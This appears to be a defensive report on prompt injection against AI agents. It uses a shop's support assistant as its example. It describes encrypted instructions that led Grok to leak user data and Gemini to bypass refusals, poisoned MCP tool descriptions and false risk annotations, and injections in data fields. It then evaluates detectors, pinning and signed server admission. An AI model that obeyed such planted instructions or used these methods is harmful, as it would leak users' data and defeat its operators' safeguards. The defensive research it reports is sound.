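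The attack exposed the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts they had written in that conversation. Grok gave no warning and did not ask for confirmation. Adversa AI demonstrated the attack itself and does not report any theft from real users.

The Gemini test was a direct injection, because the encrypted text was in the user's own prompt rather than a retrieved page. Gemini decrypted it and wrote about making an incendiary weapon, which it normally refuses to do. It encrypted the answer before returning it, so the output filter had no readable text to check either. A variant of the attack revealed Gemini's system prompt. The test shows that encryption can get text past both input and output checks, but it exposed no user's data.

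Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two further messages in August. Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. The news report *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* also stated that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication.

Adversa AI did not report the Gemini attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack still worked much less often by August. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, wrote that Gemini had improved. Adversa AI could not tell whether changed filters, a new model version or both had caused the drop, so the drop doesn't show that Google fixed this particular weakness.

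Adversa AI argues that the attack works partly because models give more weight to the output of their own code than to the text of a web page. This is plausible, but the company's published account gives no success rates and does not compare the encrypted instructions with the same instructions in plain text. Adversa AI also says that a weaker encoding might have worked. The Grok demonstration therefore shows that the attack can work, but not that it requires encryption. Adversa AI also sells a product that it says stops the attack.

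Because the model needs a code tool to decrypt the instructions, they appear in the tool's output before the model acts on them, and a filter on tool results can examine them in readable form. The application should also track where data came from. If a program processes an untrusted web page, the program's output is as untrusted as the page.

Adversa AI advises developers to review unreadable text that comes with a request to decrypt it, but not to block it for that reason alone. It also recommends an alert when an agent reads untrusted content, runs code and then contacts an unfamiliar server. The shop's assistant has no code tool, so it could not decrypt such a ticket. If the shop later adds one, for example to read spreadsheets, it should send the tool's output through the same filter as the tickets.

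### Attacks on the public web

Researchers have found thousands of planted instructions on the public web, but much less evidence of harm. Google's study used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages each month. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the files on a user's machine.

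Google found that the malicious injections were not very sophisticated and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. But it detected 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security company Forcepoint also published evidence of real injections in the same week.

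Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. Two further sources, which scan the internet for servers, brought the total to the 15,387 injections mentioned above. The table sorts them by purpose, and some appear in more than one row.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
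| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Many of these are attempts by website owners to resist automated copying. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, people posting items such as job advertisements placed 17.6%, and visitors leaving comments placed 1.8%. The shop's ticket form most resembles a comment section, and the study found only 220 injections from commenters. But Common Crawl may underrepresent pages behind a login, where a shop would keep its tickets. A hostile site can also show the injection only to AI agents, so the true number on the web is probably higher.

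Across the 5,200 summarising tests, the models followed the injection 81 times (1.6%). Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the assistant's reply doesn't prove that it resisted. The models had no tools and performed a single task, so an agent that can issue refunds might do better or worse.

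Unit 42 classed 14.2% of the attackers' aims in its dataset as data destruction, whereas only about 1% of the injections in the web study tried to make a system run harmful commands. Unit 42's most elaborate case, reported in December 2025, was a page advertising military glasses at a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working review system.

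*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint found sellers on criminal forums offering tools that put prompt injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises the calendar may read the injected instruction.

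Proofpoint had not seen attackers use these methods regularly or on a large scale. It doubted that an agent would read the hidden text in one of the PDF files as the attacker intended. It suggested that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

There is little evidence of actual losses. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims. Scans of web pages cannot add to that number, because they do not record what an agent did after reading a page. Victims may also not notice an attack, as could have happened to a Grok user. The shop should therefore give more weight to what an attacker could gain from it than to the average web page. A successful ticket could get an attacker a refund, while most injections on the web offer no money.

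### Separate inputs for documents

Prompt Shields takes the user's message in one field and documents in another. Tool outputs belong in the documents field along with retrieved text, according to *Azure Prompt Shields*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation. The shop would put the customer's complaint in the message field and the old tickets in the documents field.

The separation is useful because the same sentence can be normal in one field and suspicious in the other. A customer who writes "refund my kettle" is using the assistant as intended, but an old ticket should not contain instructions for the assistant to pay anyone. The document check looks for harmful commands, such as those to falsify information, steal data, commit fraud or disable the system. It also judges each document separately, so the shop can remove the planted ticket and still answer the honest customer.

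The filter cannot correct a mistake in how the developer sorts the text. If the shop's code pastes the tickets into the customer's message, the filter receives them as the customer's words. Text is also hard to sort when a customer pastes in a stranger's email and asks what it means, because the stranger's words then arrive in the user field. The shop could provide a separate box for pasted text and send its contents to the documents field.

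The separation also doesn't help much with business-like text or with an instruction split between two tickets. Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and tells developers to add other checks.

The developer also has to act on the filter's result. Foundry can block an attack or only annotate it, and in Microsoft's sample response the filter detects a jailbreak without blocking it. If the shop's application ignored such annotations, the injection would still reach the model.

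The two fields exist only for the filter, and the model may still receive the complaint and the tickets as one prompt.

Microsoft's Spotlighting feature applies this separation within the model's prompt. It converts documents to base-64, an encoding that represents data with 64 ordinary characters, so that the model can tell document text from the user's and developer's words and treat it as less trustworthy. The model can still decode the text and read any instructions in it, so Spotlighting makes the model less likely to follow them but cannot guarantee that it won't.

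Spotlighting is a preview feature and is off by default. It encodes text in base-64, which turns every three bytes into four characters, so 3,600 characters of plain English tickets become 4,800. The extra length raises the cost and can push a large document over the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its reply, which would puzzle a customer.

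## How can tool descriptions and data fields carry instructions?

An outside supplier who writes a tool's description can put instructions in it, and the model may obey them. The description is in the prompt for every request, because the model reads it to decide whether to use the tool, whereas a planted ticket affects the model only when a search returns it.

### How a tool description reaches the model

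Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a courier company's server, which offers a tool for tracking parcels. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The shop's application that runs the model, called the host in MCP, asks the courier's server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that defines its arguments, and the host puts all this into the prompt. When the model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, the host sends the call to that tool's server.

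MCP leaves the host to decide which servers and tools to allow. Metere (2026) writes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a typical host gives the model every tool a server lists, including any the server adds later.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosts usually put tool descriptions in the system prompt. The courier company could therefore place text there without forging a role label. Models give text in the system prompt the most weight, and some guardrails don't check it.

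### MindGuard's threat model

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who runs one of the servers connected to a host. The attacker can write anything in their own tools' metadata, but cannot change the model or other servers' tools. The user is honest, and the host follows the protocol correctly.

The attacker can try to make the model misuse a legitimate tool in two ways. One is to trigger a tool the user's request did not call for. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to create a directory, and a description on the hostile server leads it to read a private login key instead. The other is to change the arguments of a call the user did want, such as the recipient of an email. At the shop, the courier tool's description might cause the assistant to issue a refund when a customer only asked about a parcel, or to issue a requested refund for the wrong amount.

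In both cases, the model never has to call the hostile tool. A tool-call monitor would record a normal call to the shop's own payment tool and no call to the courier. Wang and colleagues left out attacks in which the hostile tool itself runs because, they argued, ordinary permission systems can detect those.

The same problem affects CaMeL, a design that protects an agent by having one model plan the work from trusted text only. The planner needs the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description enters the trusted part of the system. If the planner then writes the attacker's email address into the plan, CaMeL records the address as coming from the user, and the address passes a rule that recipients must come from the user.

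### Tracing a call to its source

MindGuard tries to identify which text led the model to make a tool call. It uses attention, the numbers inside a model that govern how much each earlier token contributes to each new one. MindGuard first discards tokens that attract strong attention whatever the text is about. It then measures the influence *w* of each source, such as the user's request or a tool's description, by squaring the attention scores between that source and the call and summing them. Squaring prevents thousands of tiny scores from adding up to a false signal.

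For every tool that the model did not call, MindGuard computes the ratio

*w*(uncalled tool) / [*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool)].

MindGuard does this once for the choice of tool and once for the arguments. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, it flags the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. Suppose the model proposes a refund, and the influences are 0.3 for the customer's request, 0.2 for the refund tool's description and 0.6 for the courier tool's description. The ratio for the courier tool is 0.6/(0.3 + 0.2) = 1.2, so a threshold of 0.9 would stop the refund.

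Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across seven configurations, it classified 95.3% of calls correctly on average, and when it detected an attack, it identified the right tool 98.6% of the time. It added less than a second per call. The threshold determines how many attacks it misses and how many harmless calls it blocks, as these results for Qwen3-8B show.

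| Threshold | Poisoned calls detected | False alarms when a poisoned description was present but had no effect | False alarms with only clean descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The bottom row is based on 68 poisoned calls, six of which MindGuard missed, and 479 clean calls. MindGuard raised no false alarms on the clean calls, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, or about 60 of them wrongly blocked in every 10,000.

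The method needs access to the model's attention scores. Organizations that run an open model can get these, but those that use a model through an ordinary API cannot, so Wang and colleagues expect model providers to be the main users. They also acknowledge that attention does not strictly show what caused a decision. They argue that an attacker would find it hard to influence a tool call without drawing the model's attention, but they did not test an attack designed to avoid it. They leave attacks spread over several turns to future work.

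The formula has two further gaps. It compares only tool descriptions, so it would not flag a refund caused by an old ticket. It also treats the called tool's description as a legitimate influence. If an attacker poisons that description, the more it influences the model, the smaller the other tools' ratios become.

### Descriptions that attract calls

An attacker can also write a description that contains no instruction and only makes the tool sound like the best choice. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) added one such tool to agents in ten simulated workplaces and measured how often the agents called it. The agents also held invented personal details that their system prompt prohibited them from disclosing.

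| Model | Called the malicious tool when the attacker knew the agent's field and tools | Called it when the attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

When the agents called the tool, they usually gave it the personal details it asked for. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks when the attacker knew the field, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Connecting the tools through MCP lowered the success rates somewhat, to between 81% and 88% for an attacker who knew the field.

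Neither defence that Mo and colleagues tried helped much against that attacker. Rewriting the user's request to remove injected text lowered the rate by at most 5 points and slightly raised it for two models, which is unsurprising because the attack was not in the request. Telling the agent to reject suspicious tools lowered the rate by at most 7 points, though it helped more against the attacker who did not know the agent's field. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose more carefully. But a flattering description contains no command for an injection filter to detect, and honest suppliers advertise their tools too. The shop can avoid competition between tools by not connecting an outside tool that does the same job as one of its own.

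### Descriptions that change arguments

More recent models remain vulnerable to a related attack. Dai and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a tool that imitates a useful one but has a poisoned description. The agent chooses the imitation and passes it an argument value chosen by the attacker. For example, when the user asks for a summary of a project report, the agent asks the file-reading tool for a private key. The tool's code can contain nothing malicious, because it just reads the file that the agent requested.

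The researchers tested the attack on six models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, with tasks from three public benchmarks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the poisoned call and none of five scanners had flagged the description. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B with the scanners and three further defences running together.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded undetected, average of six models | Descriptions flagged by at least one scanner | Attacks that succeeded against all defences together |
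|---|---|---|---|
| MSB | 93.8% | 0% | 81.2% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 81.5% | 0% | 66.7% |
| MCPTox | 63.8% | 18.7% | 50.7% |

The MCPTox figures are probably the most reliable, because results for single models on the other two benchmarks move in steps of about six points, which suggests that each has fewer than 20 tasks. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower attack success on MCPTox to the wording of its requests, which state arguments outright, such as the path of the file to read. It is harder for an attacker to replace a value the user has given than to supply one the user left open. The shop can therefore have its own code fill in the order number and amount, so that the model has no missing values to fill in from a description.

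Tool descriptions are hard to scan in a way that tickets are not, because even a harmless description is supposed to instruct the model on when and how to use the tool. The researchers compared five scanners, which flagged at most 1.3% of harmless descriptions but missed most of the poisoned ones. They excluded a sixth, DataSentinel, because it flagged between 85.5% and 100% of harmless descriptions.

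Limiting the length of tool descriptions helps against cruder attacks. One earlier method produced descriptions about 40 times as long as the typical harmless one, and its success rate fell from 81.2% to 31% when the researchers restricted the length. The new attack's descriptions average 70 tokens, well within OpenAI's limit of 1,024 characters. By the paper's figures, that is still roughly nine times the typical harmless length on that benchmark, so a reviewer who compared an imitation with the original tool could notice the difference in length.

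### When a server rates its own tools

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can attach annotations, short labels that describe how risky a tool is. A guardrail might use them to decide which calls need a person's approval. The project's March article on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints. If a server omits one, the client, the part of the host that connects to the server, should assume the more dangerous answer. The risk is that a server falsely gives the safer answer.

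| Hint | Assumed if missing | What a client may do on the safer answer | What can happen if that answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | Skip the confirmation | The tool changes or deletes records without anyone's approval |
| Destructive | Yes | Omit the warning | A person approves a deletion, thinking it only adds something |
| Safe to repeat | No | Retry after an error | The payment system issues the same £30 refund twice |
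| Deals with outside parties | Yes | Examine the result less closely | Text from a stranger enters the prompt as if the shop had written it |

The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original design discussion, one of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The project compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

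In practice, most clients trust a server once someone has installed it. If a guardrail automatically approves calls marked "read-only", the courier company can decide which of its own tools the guardrail checks. This is the same mistake as letting a customer use a request to choose which guardrails apply.

A "read-only" label on a tool can mislead even when it is true. The label means only that the tool doesn't change records. A parcel tracker can meet that definition, but the assistant may still send it a customer's name and address as arguments, and the label gives no assurance about what the server does with them. The risk also depends on which other tools are available. An email search tool is fairly harmless alone, but not when the assistant also has a tool that can send the results to a stranger.

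The shop can still use the hints to add checks. If an unfamiliar server marks a tool as destructive, the guardrail can ask for confirmation, since a false label would waste only a little time. The guardrail should ignore any hint that would remove a check and rely on the shop's own list of tools for that decision. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. The new annotations might help a client detect risky combinations of tools, but a hostile server could falsify those too.

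### Titles, file names and sensor labels

Prompts can include other metadata besides tool descriptions. When the shop's code adds an old ticket, it may also add the subject line, the sender's name and the file names of attached photographs. Customers write all of these. If the filter examines only the body of the ticket, someone can put an instruction in the subject line or a photograph's file name. A customer could also give a ticket the same title as the shop's refund policy, and the model might then treat the complaint as an official document.

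Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested what an attacker could do by controlling only a data field. Their simulated agent used German data to track electricity demand and adjust generation, and a language model explained each action to the human operator. Every demand reading had a text field naming its source. The attacker could write in that field but could not change the numbers, read the prompt or contact the model in any other way. In a real system, an attacker might get this access by compromising a data supplier or registering as one.

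The researchers tried five familiar types of injection on three models. Attempts to make the model reveal information from its prompt, such as the assumed capacity of the grid, succeeded on all three. Gemini also followed three of the other four types, Claude-3-Opus followed one, and GPT-4o followed none. An attacker would still need a way to read the explanation to get the leaked information. But a false explanation could do harm even if the attacker never sees it, because the operator relies on the explanation to supervise the agent.

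Raval and colleagues describe this experiment as the weakest evidence in their paper. They do not give the number of attempts for each result, and their table and chart disagree on some results. The models are also several generations old. The experiment shows that a source label can be enough to steer a model, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often this would work.

The paper suggests restricting such fields to fixed types and lengths but did not test this. The idea is sound where a field has few legitimate values. The shop can replace the name of an uploaded file with "photo 1", convert dates to a standard form, and accept a product category only if it is on the shop's list. An attacker who can only choose among values the shop wrote cannot write an instruction into the field. A length limit alone is weaker because an instruction can be short.

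Subject lines and personal names have to remain free text, so the filter should receive them with the ticket body. Any field the model doesn't need is better left out.

### Pinning descriptions and watching for changes

The shop can review the courier's tool once and *pin* the approved version. Its host stores the name, description, schema and annotations, and gives the model that copy instead of whatever the server currently offers. The courier company cannot change the model's instructions after the review. The pin should also identify the server, because the MCP specification recommends unique tool names only within a server. Otherwise, another server could offer a tool with the same name and receive calls meant for the courier.

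Pinning does not protect against a description that was harmful from the start, unless the reviewer notices. The results from Dai and colleagues suggest that scanners alone won't catch such descriptions, so a person should read each one and ask why every sentence is there. Pinning also does not control the tool's code, so the courier company could start recording customers' addresses without changing the description. When an honest supplier updates a tool's schema, calls based on the old one may fail until someone approves the new one.

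Metere describes a monitor that records a tool's definition when it first receives it, then checks later tool lists against that record and raises an alert if the definition changes. It would catch a tool that starts asking for personal details. It would also catch a read-only tool that begins to modify data, but only if the server lists the change. If the alert only writes to a log, the model may read the new description before anyone reads the alert, so the host should keep using the old version or disable the tool until someone has reviewed the change. If the first description was already poisoned, the monitor will treat it as normal.

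The July 2026 revision of MCP makes reviews somewhat more reliable because a server's tool list should no longer vary between connections, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A reviewer should therefore get the same list as the live assistant, although a hostile server can break this rule. Tool lists now also specify how long a client may reuse them, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This reduces traffic but does not replace a pin, because the client fetches whatever the server offers once the period ends.

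### Admitting only attested servers

Metere proposes a way for a host to decide which servers to use. The server publishes a small signed file that gives its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before any tool call, the host checks that the signature is valid, that it trusts the signer, and that the signer may vouch for that class of data. The file can also name the server's permitted addresses, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. The host accepts calls only to tools that the shop has approved for that server, and logs its decisions.

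In Metere's tests, a small language model produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the approved list, along with 14,378 forged files. The host rejected all of them, as designed, and sent nothing over the network. It requires an exact name and a valid signature, and the model had no signing key. The tests show that the software enforces these checks correctly, but they did not cover poisoned descriptions.

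The signed file contains the server's identity, version and clearance, but not its tool list, so an admitted server can rewrite its tool descriptions without invalidating the signature. Metere acknowledges that the scheme doesn't address such changes, or an admitted server that misuses its permitted tools, and recommends combining the scheme with a change monitor.

The host applies the list of approved tools when the model makes a call, but by then the model has already read the server's full tool list. In MindGuard's threat model, a poisoned description works even if its tool is never called, so a forbidden courier tool could still influence a permitted refund. The shop should remove unapproved tools from the server's list before it reaches the model, as well as refusing calls to them.

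The scheme is also not part of MCP, and public servers do not publish the signed file. To use Google's Gmail server, Metere's company had to sign a local record approving it. The scheme as published has no way to revoke a single file early, and a file expires only if its signer's key does.

| Attack | Pinned descriptions | Alerts on changes | Attested admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved server offers a tool | Stopped, if the host loads only pinned tools | Survives, because there is no earlier version to compare | Calls stopped, but the host must also keep the description out of the prompt |
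| The description was harmful from the start | Survives if the reviewer misses it | Survives | Survives if the shop admits the server |
| The description changes after approval | Stopped | Stopped only if the host holds back the new version | Survives |
| The tool's behaviour changes but its description does not | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A tool result, title or label contains an instruction | Survives | Survives | Survives |

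For a tool as simple as parcel tracking, the shop can replace all of the courier company's wording with its own one-sentence description and a schema that accepts only a tracking number. The prompt then contains no text from the courier company until the assistant calls the tool. The tool's responses can still carry instructions, so the shop should extract the delivery status and date from each one and discard the rest.

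## How well do injection detectors work on the text that agents read?

The shop can reduce a courier's response to a status and a date, but not an old ticket, because the assistant needs the customer's own words. The usual defence for such text is a detector, typically a small classifier that checks each tool result before the model reads it. A detector can miss an injection or flag a harmless ticket. Nearly all tickets are harmless, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the detector is rarely wrong.

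### Rare attacks and false alarms

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of the detector's alerts that are real attacks, and it depends on both rates and on how common attacks are.

Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 tool results, 10 of which contain an injection. A detector with a 95% detection rate flags 9.5 of the 10 on average. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless results. Its precision is 9.5/209.3, or about 4.5%, which means about 21 false alerts for every real one.

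In general, if a share π of the results contain injections, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

Increasing the detection rate to 100% would raise precision to only 4.8%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, as the table shows for the same 10,000 results with the detection rate held at 95%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts | Precision | Harmless 20-result tasks interrupted |
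|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.7% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% | 2% |

The last column assumes that any alert stops the task and that the detector's errors are independent. At a false-positive rate of 2% per result, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless results is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Injections may be much rarer than one in a thousand. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, the detector with a 2% false positive rate would raise about 2,600 false alarms for every injection it caught. A shop that pays refunds probably attracts more attacks than the average web page, but it can't know the rate in advance.

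In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that checks records of agents' tool calls for signs of hijacking. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its share.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a Meta monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal. On recorded sessions from AgentDojo, the public set of injection tests, the monitor scored a hijacked session above a harmless one about 93% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of the alerts it raised using an open Llama model would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share would rise to 32% on the same sessions, but it would be only 5.4% on a second benchmark.

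### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool results

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu also tested two "judges", general-purpose language models that received the user's request along with each tool result.

Liu measured false positives on tool results that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, and Liu ran those calls in the benchmark's simulated environment without a language model or any planted attacks. This produced 339 results from 97 tasks, and any alert on them was a false positive.

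Liu then planted attacks in the environment, ran the same calls again, and labelled any result that differed from its clean version as injected. An earlier search for the attack's exact words had mislabelled every result containing one of the attacks as harmless, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats a result.

Liu repeated the procedure with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and obtained 1,533 harmless results from 675 tasks. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions to the product names, since outside sellers would write those names on a real marketplace.

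The next table shows false positives for seven of the detectors at their default thresholds. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results.

| Detector | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
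| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a two-word confirmation, and PIGuard gives it an attack score of 1.00, so the agent never pays the bill.

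AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 results each. If PIGuard's false alarms were independent, it would have blocked about 70% of the tasks, but it blocked 59.8%. Differences in task length explain part of the gap, and the false alarms probably also cluster in certain tasks. The 33% in the earlier example may therefore be somewhat too high for a real detector.

Prompt Guard 2's rate of false alarms on τ-bench could be about 0.2%, even though the table shows zero. At that rate, it would raise 20 false alarms in 10,000 results, twice the number of real attacks in the example.

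Detectors with high false-positive rates on AgentDojo tended to have high rates on τ-bench too, but their rates on ordinary prose did not predict either. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench tool results. Even a test on another agent's tool results can be misleading, since Prismor's false-positive rate was seven times higher on τ-bench than on AgentDojo. The shop therefore has to test a detector on results from its own tools.

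### Which attacks the detectors caught

Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless results. This favours the detectors a little, because Liu chose the thresholds on the same results used for the test, whereas a shop would have to choose them in advance. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted.

| Detector or judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
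|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge using Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge using Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

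A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless results in the same test. A stricter threshold reduced these false alarms, but PIGuard then missed almost every injection.

The judges' input included the user's request, yet they caught fewer injections than the best detectors. Both judges are small models from 2024, and Liu tried only one prompt, though the wording of a judge's prompt can greatly affect its detection rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested a Llama judge with four prompts, and the judge's detection rate on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

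Detection also depends on the attacker's aim. All the AgentDojo attacks try to trigger an action, such as sending money. Some BIPIA attacks try to make the model do an unrelated, harmless task, and no detector or judge except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these. Other BIPIA attacks change how the model answers the user's question, and the Qwen judge caught only 1% of them, possibly because its prompt was about unrequested actions. A ticket that tries to trigger a refund is closer to the AgentDojo attacks, while one that makes the assistant misstate the returns policy is closer to the attacks that the Qwen judge missed.

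### What the detectors had learned

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples. Liu tested it on attacks from the other half of the benchmark, but these came from the same generator as the training examples and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it inside a tool result. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, without tool results around them. It caught 52.1% of the tool results with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it had not. Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks. As far as Liu could find, it had trained on none of the benchmarks' attacks, but it had trained on other instructions planted in documents and tool results.

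Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The PIGuard comparison supports this well, but only two of the fifteen detectors had enough public training data to audit. Prompt Guard 2 is a partial exception because it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation mentions no training on agent data.

Fomin found a similar weakness in probes that use a language model's internal activity to detect attacks. Classifiers are usually trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin instead tested the probes on one whole dataset at a time, after training them on the others. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so guessing gives 50%. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 99.6% in the usual test to 91.2% in Fomin's. Across four models, it fell by 8.0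 to 16.5 percentage points.

The usual test is easier partly because a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to classify its texts correctly. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard ways of making classifiers depend less on the dataset, and none closed the gap.

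Abbasi and colleagues found an even larger drop. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of computer-generated agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, where all five performed at about chance. One of them, which read the full text of each session, had an AUC of 99.9% on AgentDrift. Its strongest sign of a harmless session was the string "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, kept its accuracy in ranking the sessions.

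### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Liu's harmless results contained no suspicious language. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts that did contain such language, such as a question about why a certain attack phrase is dangerous. They took 872 prompts about security and model behaviour from public collections and wrote 600 more.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors. On ordinary text, the best one caught 98.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31.4% of the harmless public prompts about security and 48.1% of the harmless ones that Shire and Kim wrote. About a third of these prompts scored above 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would still have flagged them. For all three detectors, any threshold that kept overall accuracy high still flagged more than 10% of the public prompts.

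More training data helped only with text like the new examples. When Shire and Kim added 419 of their own harmless examples, the false-positive rate on the prompts they had written fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on text from the same source as the new examples would wrongly think the problem was solved.

These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the figures do not predict how often false alarms would occur in normal use. The figures are most relevant to a software company whose customers discuss prompts and security. A kettle shop has less to worry about, but a mention of a kettle's instructions could still count towards a false alarm in the simplest of the three detectors, where "instructions" was among the words that counted strongly towards an attack.

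Such text also makes attacks harder to find. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, an existing safeguard, on attacks mixed with similarly worded harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks.

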